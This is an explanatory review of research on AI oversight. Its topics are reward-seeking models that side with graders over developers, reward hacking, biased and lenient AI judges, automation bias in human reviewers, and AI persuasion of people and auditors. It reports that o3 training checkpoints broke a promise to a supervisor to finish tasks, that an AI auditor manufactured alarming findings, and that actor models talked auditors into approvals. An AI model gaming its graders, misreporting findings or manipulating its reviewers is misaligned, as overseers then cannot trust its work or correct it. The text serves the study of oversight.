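Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to be high together. In the quotation example, s is 1 for an answer with a quotation and 0 for one without. One training step makes answers with a quotation about 1.17 times as common and answers without one about 0.83 times as common. The covariance is 0.083, which is the rise from 50% to 58% in the share of answers with a quotation. The equation holds regardless of why the trait and the reward go together. A trait can't spread if no answer shows it, however strongly it would have been rewarded.

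Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured sycophancy as how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. The equation closely matched how sycophancy changed during training.

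Better raters wouldn't remove this weakness, because even a grader that always judges answers correctly can reinforce a model's deference to people who are usually right. The model is then less accurate when those people are wrong. An arithmetic exercise can't show how large this effect is in a commercial chatbot, which also receives many other kinds of training.

### Following the grader over the developer

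Commercial models now get much of their training from automated graders, such as programs that run tests on code. A model might learn to do the task or to work out what the grader rewards. Both earn full marks as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so a good score doesn't show which one the model learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that such beliefs change its behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote fake articles and textbooks about the grader's preferences and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, for example, the grader liked a certain coding style and the developer disliked it. In the other, their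 tastes were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it − rate when the developer likes it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against the company's leadership, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to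 authority in general.

In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, much as if finishing the task was what counted.

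The models sometimes stated the motive in their written reasoning. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%. So in at least some transcripts they acted to please the grader without mentioning it, and a reviewer who only searched the reasoning for the word "grader" would have missed those cases.

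Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training models to please one known party. On short programming tasks, the largest gap pointed to that party, though the results were weaker for a model trained to please users.

A grader gap measures whom a model is trying to please, not whether the grader reaches a wrong verdict as a result. Following a competent grader does no harm, and in the promise experiment the grader that rewarded honesty got mostly honest behaviour. But the same model might exploit a grader's mistakes, including those of an evaluator it met only after training. High marks on a safety test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is grading it.

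### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit of working out what the grader wants is useful on every task, so more varied training may not remove it. Such training might still remove tricks that work on one task, since they usually fail on others.

If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that suits only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts, while a habit that works everywhere can earn it in all 10,000. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 kinds of task instead, each trick can earn reward in only 10 attempts, while the general habit can still earn it in all of them.

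*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. The variety needed, plotted against reward-seeking's initial frequency on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

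Doing the task as intended also works across many tasks, so variety in the training tasks can't by itself explain why a model would come to prefer pleasing the grader. Thinking about the grader would also have to be easier to learn, or the graders would sometimes have to be wrong. The loopholes Anthropic found in its own training tasks suggest that faulty grading is common enough to matter. If so, correcting the graders may do more good than reducing the variety of tasks, which would also make models less capable.

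### Artificial set-ups and released models

Researchers can readily produce these behaviours by building opportunities for them into training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference, trained models on four games with deliberate loopholes. In one game the model evaluated itself, and in another it could tamper with its reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

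Models don't always learn to exploit loopholes in their grading, though. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI couldn't produce high rates of reward hacking in any training run that it could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task that contained errors but passed incomplete tests. Mistaking such attempts for hacks could inflate other counts of reward hacking too, because a program that passes a weak test looks the same whether or not the model meant to exploit the test.

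Training for a practical purpose can go wrong in the same way. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded each investigation with a separate score, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. It won over its grader by making other systems look worse, so training an AI auditor on approval can lead it to wrongly reject systems as well as wrongly approve them. The auditor became more reliable when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half the training consisted of cases meant to teach it not to raise false alarms.

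Evidence about released models is more limited and less consistent. Højmark and colleagues measured an average grader gap of 33 percentage points on one coding-style choice in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a gap of 2 points. In versions that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks, the gaps rose to 86 and 15 points, respectively. The measure therefore detects this kind of training, but the unmodified models differ too much to assume that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

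The trend in o3 may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically increase reward-seeking, though one student project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

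Anthropic has looked for a related trait, awareness of being graded, in its own models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with it. The model then showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that its graders encouraged, and Anthropic saw no large increase in bad behaviour. The signals were also weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks. For these models, the measured effect was mostly on presentation, though that is also one of the things that misled Wen and colleagues' human raters.

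## Experiments with people who review with AI help

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study judged a system that argued for its own answers. Many overseers instead get help from a second AI system, which summarises the case or suggests a verdict. Researchers studied such advice in cockpits and hospitals long before anyone used it to review AI. An experiment that measures the influence effect of such advice is most informative when some of the advice is wrong, because advice that is always right can't lead people into error.

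### Pilots and doctors

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. In flight simulators, professional pilots overlooked problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports an error rate of about 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the mistake.

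Doctors make similar errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs because of the error.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which didn't exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

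Those falls probably overstate the harm, because they are measured against performance with correct advice rather than with no advice. Some of the correct readings may have depended on a correct suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

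### Officials, police officers and judges

People may also follow advice selectively, when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this *selective adherence* in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Decision Making*. They gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted, and varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

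Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in their first two experiments, on members of the public, who followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference. A third experiment, on civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective adherence to predictions. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in pursuing childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. The study therefore provides evidence of selective adherence among the public but not among officials, whose behaviour the idea was meant to explain.

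Comparing people's trust in an algorithm with their trust in a human expert is also a narrow test. If an auditor trusts a mistaken AI assistant as much as a mistaken colleague, the auditor would show no automation bias by this measure, but would still reach the wrong verdict.

*'Just like I thought'*, published in 2023, found a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their own intuition. This gives officers with sound intuition some protection against bad advice, but it also means that good advice may fail to correct an officer who is mistaken. If auditors behave the same way, one who expects a system to pass will readily accept a reassuring summary and resist an alarming one.

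Judges seem harder to sway in either direction. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk assessment tool's recommendations in some cases but not others. They did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The radiologists' results are therefore a poor guide to how much machine advice sways professionals in general.

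### Peer reviewers at an AI conference

A peer reviewer's job resembles an AI evaluator's, since both read a long technical document, look for weaknesses and give it a score. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could post private comments on it. The comments pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore them.

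Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received the feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. When two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to a typical review.

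The feedback had little effect on scores or acceptance decisions. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed a score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and average score changes did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, which was also not a statistically significant difference. A rough calculation from the number of papers gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points for this difference, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a small one.

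The design helps explain this result, since the AI system never saw the reviewers' scores and was told to improve existing criticisms, not to add new ones. Mythos 5 had a broader role when it commented on the substance of Anthropic's draft alignment chapter. The ICLR trial shows that an assistant confined to clarity can improve reviews without changing verdicts much, but it doesn't test an assistant that forms its own judgment about the verdict.

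The trial also had no independent way to establish which papers deserved acceptance. In a 2014 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, two independent committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. If the feedback did slightly raise the acceptance rate, nobody could tell whether the additional acceptances were mistakes.

### Why explanations can raise agreement without raising accuracy

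Fact-checking has clearer right answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They also ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time.

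Different groups of workers then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output on these hard sentences. One group saw its search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts. When the AI's verdict was correct, this group was right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, the group did significantly worse than unaided workers, who were right 61.5% of the time. Overall, the group was not significantly more accurate than unaided workers.

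The arithmetic shows how the two effects can cancel. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, G the gain in accuracy on those cases, and L the loss on the others. For a verdict with two options,

change in accuracy = pG − (1 − p)L

change in agreement with the AI = pG + (1 − p)L

Here p is 0.605 and G is 14.7 percentage points. If L were 22.5 points, accuracy would stay at about 67%, while agreement with the AI would rise from 58% to 76%. An organisation would be mistaken to take this growing agreement as a sign that its reviewers and AI assistant were both working well.

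Explanations can have this effect because they support the AI's verdict whether or not it is right. A plausible argument for a wrong verdict gives a reviewer a new reason to accept that verdict, and following the argument takes less effort than repeating the search behind it. An explanation improves accuracy only if it makes errors easier to spot. Jain and colleagues also showed workers two opposing explanations, as in a debate. This removed the harm when the AI was wrong but also the benefit when it was right, possibly because workers ignored both explanations.

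*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem when people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Given a detailed list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Extra confidence without extra accuracy could make oversight worse, since a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

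### When AI help made reviewers more accurate

One form of help in Jain and colleagues' experiment did work. Workers who saw only the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, well above the 71.3% for unaided workers. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for unaided workers.

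Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and had several workers with this kind of help vote on the rest. This method got 91.3% of all the sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided workers. The method depended on the AI usually being less confident when it was wrong. If an AI judge were confidently lenient towards its own developer's models, no person would review those cases.

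AI help has sometimes improved doctors' performance too. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* compared 400 patients whose doctors had AI assistance with 395 whose doctors did not. Doctors with AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 59.1% of patients, versus 46.6% for doctors without it. They did not remove significantly more harmless tissue. The improvement was significant for doctors who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies but not for the others.

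*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports the opposite pattern, in which a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased. Experience therefore doesn't predict who gains. A better predictor may be whether the AI points out something the person would have missed but can assess once they see it. An expert shown a suspicious patch of tissue can inspect it immediately, but a specialist in blood diseases may already have thought of every diagnosis on the list.

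Access to a capable model does not necessarily improve people's judgment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) suggests that the timing of review matters. The study's 16 participants caught errors by taking part in an agent's decisions as it worked, and the researchers believe a review at the end would have missed those errors. The idea is promising, but the study is too small to establish the effect.

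AI help that works at first may also stop working. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the workers evidence no longer improved their results on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than working alone. An assistant that passes a test with new auditors could therefore harm the same auditors' work once they gain experience.

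### Conversations that change people's decisions

In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice without trying to persuade anyone. Google DeepMind tested a model that was told to persuade people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 10,101 crowd workers in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant stated an initial view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option. Others read cards that favoured one option.

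The researchers gave the model one of two kinds of instructions. One kind set a goal and told the model not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The other told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many participants who initially leaned against the promoted side switched to it.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
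|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For investments, talking to the AI made participants 27 to 30 percentage points more likely to switch than reading the cards did. Participants could also stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy, and about 60% to 62% of those who talked to the AI did so, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. For supplements, the AI given only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive on supplements, possibly because of its safeguards for health topics, and the supplement cards were unusually persuasive.

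In the policy conversations, participants were not significantly more likely to change their minds when the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. With those instructions, 30.3% of its replies contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, but this does not show that they reduced it. A reviewer who looks for manipulative language in an AI assistant's advice could therefore miss much of the advice's influence.

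Warning people may not help much either. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer people towards sponsored products. When the researchers labelled those products and told participants that the chatbot would promote some items, 55.5% still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent reduced the figure to 40.7%. These results fit Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, in which the receiver knows what the sender wants and is still swayed, although shoppers may simply have found the open sales pitch useful.

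### From the general public to trained auditors

Most participants in these persuasion experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. Even *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used experts only to compete with the AI at persuasion. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement with positions on British policy before and after a conversation. The study compares how persuasive a model and a skilled human can be, but it doesn't measure how well an expert can resist the model.

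Auditors have several advantages over these participants. They usually have more time, can ask for the underlying records and may have to defend their findings to colleagues. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiment, participants couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up. Many of the questions had no correct answer, so a change of opinion about a policy wasn't necessarily an error. An auditor with access to the logs can check factual questions, such as whether a model deleted a file without permission.

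But the experiments with professionals show that expertise doesn't remove the risk. The very experienced radiologists still misread most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Even a well-trained auditor with thousands of long transcripts to cover may find AI output hard to verify. It is reasonable to expect AI advice to move auditors' judgments in the same direction as other people's, but the 27 to 30 points from the investment experiment can't be used to estimate how far.

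None of these experiments tested professional auditors of AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most empirical research on AI oversight relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual work. Auditors also have to decide what to look for. An AI assistant could influence that choice without suggesting a verdict, and an experiment that gives each participant a ready-made case can't detect that influence.

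### Slow change and loss of skill

An hour-long experiment can show that an AI's advice changes a reviewer's verdict, but not how a year of working with the same assistant affects the reviewer. The World Economic Forum article argues that overseers need practice to stay competent, and that AI takes that practice away by doing the work for them. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may get worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. The EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but overseers who have lost the skill to check the work can't make up for it by staying alert.

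Colonoscopy offers some of the most direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, which followed doctors forward from a planned starting point.

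Loss of skill isn't inevitable. Workers in Jain and colleagues' study became better at unaided fact-checking between the first and last rounds, although many of them may have had AI help in the rounds between. But they were still doing the checking themselves, and the researchers had not designed the study to measure skill loss. Less able workers may also have dropped out.

A change in standards, of the kind Carroll and colleagues analysed, would be even harder to detect. An auditor might still be able to spot a fault but no longer think it serious enough to report. A test of her accuracy on questions of fact would miss this. Having her judge some of her early cases again, without the assistant or her old notes, would show whether her verdicts had changed, but not whether the assistant had caused the change.

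## Experiments with AI graders and auditors

An AI judge doesn't lose its skills through lack of practice, and a developer can run it on every transcript instead of a small sample. Its verdicts can still depend on factors unrelated to the merits of a case, such as which model did the work, how that model defends it, or which background documents are in the judge's prompt. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time and repeat the test thousands of times, which is rarely possible with human reviewers.

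### Does a judge favour its own answers?

In the usual test for self-preference, a judge model compares two answers to the same question, its own and another model's, and picks the better one. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran this test on summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They reported that the more reliably a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, which suggested that judges were rewarding their own writing because it was theirs.

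But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If its answers are better 60% of the time and it votes for itself 70% of the time, only the extra 10 percentage points can be bias. Later studies therefore counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this method too. The method selects cases the model got wrong, so the model may also be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones in those cases. A judge that chose at random would pick its own inferior answer half the time without preferring itself.

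They added a control. They took out the judge's wrong answer, put in another model's wrong answer to the same question, and asked the judge to vote again. The measure of self-preference is then

excess = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 queries. Some of the results were:

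| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Mathematics | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | General knowledge | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model looked strongly biased by the old measure, but it voted for other models' wrong answers as often as for its own. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summary than for another model's. GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were worse, so this reversal depends on its judgment.

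Roytburg and colleagues also report that poor judgment accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. In the conference abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the same number describes a different quantity, so the 51% figure is safer to quote.

The remaining half is still a problem. On the general knowledge test, 7 of 11 judges showed a significant excess, and it was largest in some of the biggest models. Qwen2.5 72B had a 20-point excess in mathematics, based on only 20 problems, but it also had a 19-point excess in general knowledge. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting, which earlier work had recommended, helped some models but made the Qwen models more biased.

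The control isn't perfect, because some wrong answers are worse than others. If the judge's own wrong answers were usually closer to the truth, preferring them would be justified. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and the models that replaced them had similar overall success rates, which makes a large difference in the quality of their wrong answers unlikely.

Tests of newer models also need controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten recent models scored their own work and others' work. Before any correction, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave their own work significantly higher scores, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model gave theirs significantly lower scores, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Two of the ten judges were of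 little use for the comparison because at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

A judge may pass inferior work because it favours its own answers or because it can't tell good work from bad. Replacing it with another judge of equal ability would help only in the first case.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge can also be lenient towards answers from related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges' rankings of medical answers with those of a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Judges were about equally generous to answers from other models in their own family (the same developer's series).

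A grader can overrate a related model's answers without favoring them for their source, because the two models may share the same errors. Suppose that both have learned from their training data that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't. Each will repeat the error in its own answers and mark the other's answer as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of such overlap called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. CAPA therefore compares their agreement with what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

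CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions with k options, if the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂,

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

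CAPA measures how similar two models are, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. An older measure counted them as agreement, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would have looked identical. CAPA also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so a model that gives an answer a 51% probability counts as close to one that gives it 49%.

Suppose a judge and an audited system each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with full confidence. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

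The overlap can matter far more than the judge's accuracy. In a simple example, the judge approves any answer that matches its own. If the two models are unrelated, they choose the same wrong option on about 1.3% of questions, so the judge approves about 7% of the audited system's errors. If the 90% agreement instead consists of 75% of questions where both are right and 15% where both make the same mistake, the audited system is still wrong on 20% of questions, but the judge approves three-quarters of those errors. A benchmark of the judge's accuracy would show 80% in both cases.

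Goel and colleagues looked for this effect with 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate accuracy and CAPA. The judges marked each free-form answer right or wrong without access to the solution.

The judge Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order.

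All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even when those models came from other families. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it graded averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models are both more similar to a good judge and more deserving of high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones, and it remained statistically significant for every judge.

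The lower figures for larger judges are encouraging, but the study also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from a rival company or appointing a panel of several judges will provide less independence than it appears to.

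Goel and colleagues found only a correlation, because they did not make any model more or less similar to its judge. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the 130 models predate 2026's leading systems. The mechanism is also most plausible for questions of fact. Two models that make the same errors in chemistry may not make the same errors when deciding whether an agent exceeded its permissions.

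### What a change of label can reveal

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models grade the same transcript differently when the instructions attribute it to Claude rather than to another company's model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for earlier models. In the test, a small Claude model carried out tasks and sometimes took an unacceptable action, such as extending its own permissions or misleading the user. Other Claude models then graded how safe its conduct was.

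Claude Haiku 4.5 was noticeably more lenient when told that Claude had written the transcript, especially when the instructions also reminded it that it was Claude. The effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was below 0.1 points and not statistically significant. Mythos 5.1 later showed a bias of about 0.1 points.

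These numbers are reassuring about the effect of labels, but they don't measure shared mistakes or a preference for familiar prose. Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a model that it wasn't testing as a grader, so that no grader could recognise its own work. Each comparison also used the same transcripts under both labels, so a grader that overlooked a certain kind of misconduct would overlook it both times, and the measured bias would be zero.

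*The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggests that AI judges' preference for their own answers comes mostly from something other than being told which model wrote each answer. When the researchers gave the medical judges this information, self-preference fell by about 8%, so hiding the names, an obvious safeguard, did not reduce the bias. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers after the researchers removed the scoring criteria.

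Familiar wording could partly explain any preference AI judges show for models from their own family. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) is designed to test this explanation. No judge scores its own output, and the researchers record the probability each judge assigns to the answers it scores. They can then check whether a preference for the judge's family shrinks once they account for these probabilities.

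Together, these studies support a narrower claim than the one that made self-preference well known. AI judges often rate their own and related models' work too highly, but much of the early evidence did not separate this bias from poor judgment, and recognising a name seems to explain little of it. To find out whether a judge is too lenient to a related model, an evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with the ground truth or, failing that, with those of unrelated judges.

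### When the audited party answers back

Human auditors normally let the party under review respond to a draft finding, since the auditor may have misread the evidence. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), Rohit Krishnan tested the same procedure with AI systems.

Krishnan ran 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures in model cards, which describe a model's performance and limits. In each case, one AI model, the actor, had made a decision that the evidence almost supported. The actor submitted its reasons, and a second model, the auditor, recorded a private verdict. In most versions, the actor responded to the auditor's concerns before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the response contained any new evidence that the rules allowed.

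The main measure counts cases in which the auditor was suspicious at first, the actor added no new evidence, and the auditor approved anyway, with or without caveats. This happened 12% of the time. When the actor had no chance to respond, the auditor approved none of 25 cases, but that is too few to show that the true rate is zero.

In one case, an actor wanted to certify a model that had met its overall target but performed poorly for small-business customers. Under company policy, such a weakness counted unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved plan to deal with it. The auditor correctly noted that the evidence didn't show whether the company had done either. The actor conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that certification with an explicit disclosure would be reasonable and that later tests could deal with the weakness. Responses like this one could turn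 an unresolved objection into a caveat on an approval, even though the model's performance hadn't changed.

The actor probably made its argument more effective by conceding the auditor's finding, since the auditor could then approve the decision without contradicting its earlier verdict. A rational reviewer of the kind Milgrom and Roberts describe would give the argument little weight, because an actor that wants approval would make it whether or not the model was fit for use.

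Krishnan then added a reminder to the auditor's instructions to stay independent and accept legitimate clarifications, but not to treat confidence, urgency or a polished explanation as evidence. The rate fell from 12% to 4%. All the remaining failures involved model cards, and they were concentrated in cases where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. An actor that knows which doubt is holding up approval can address only that doubt.

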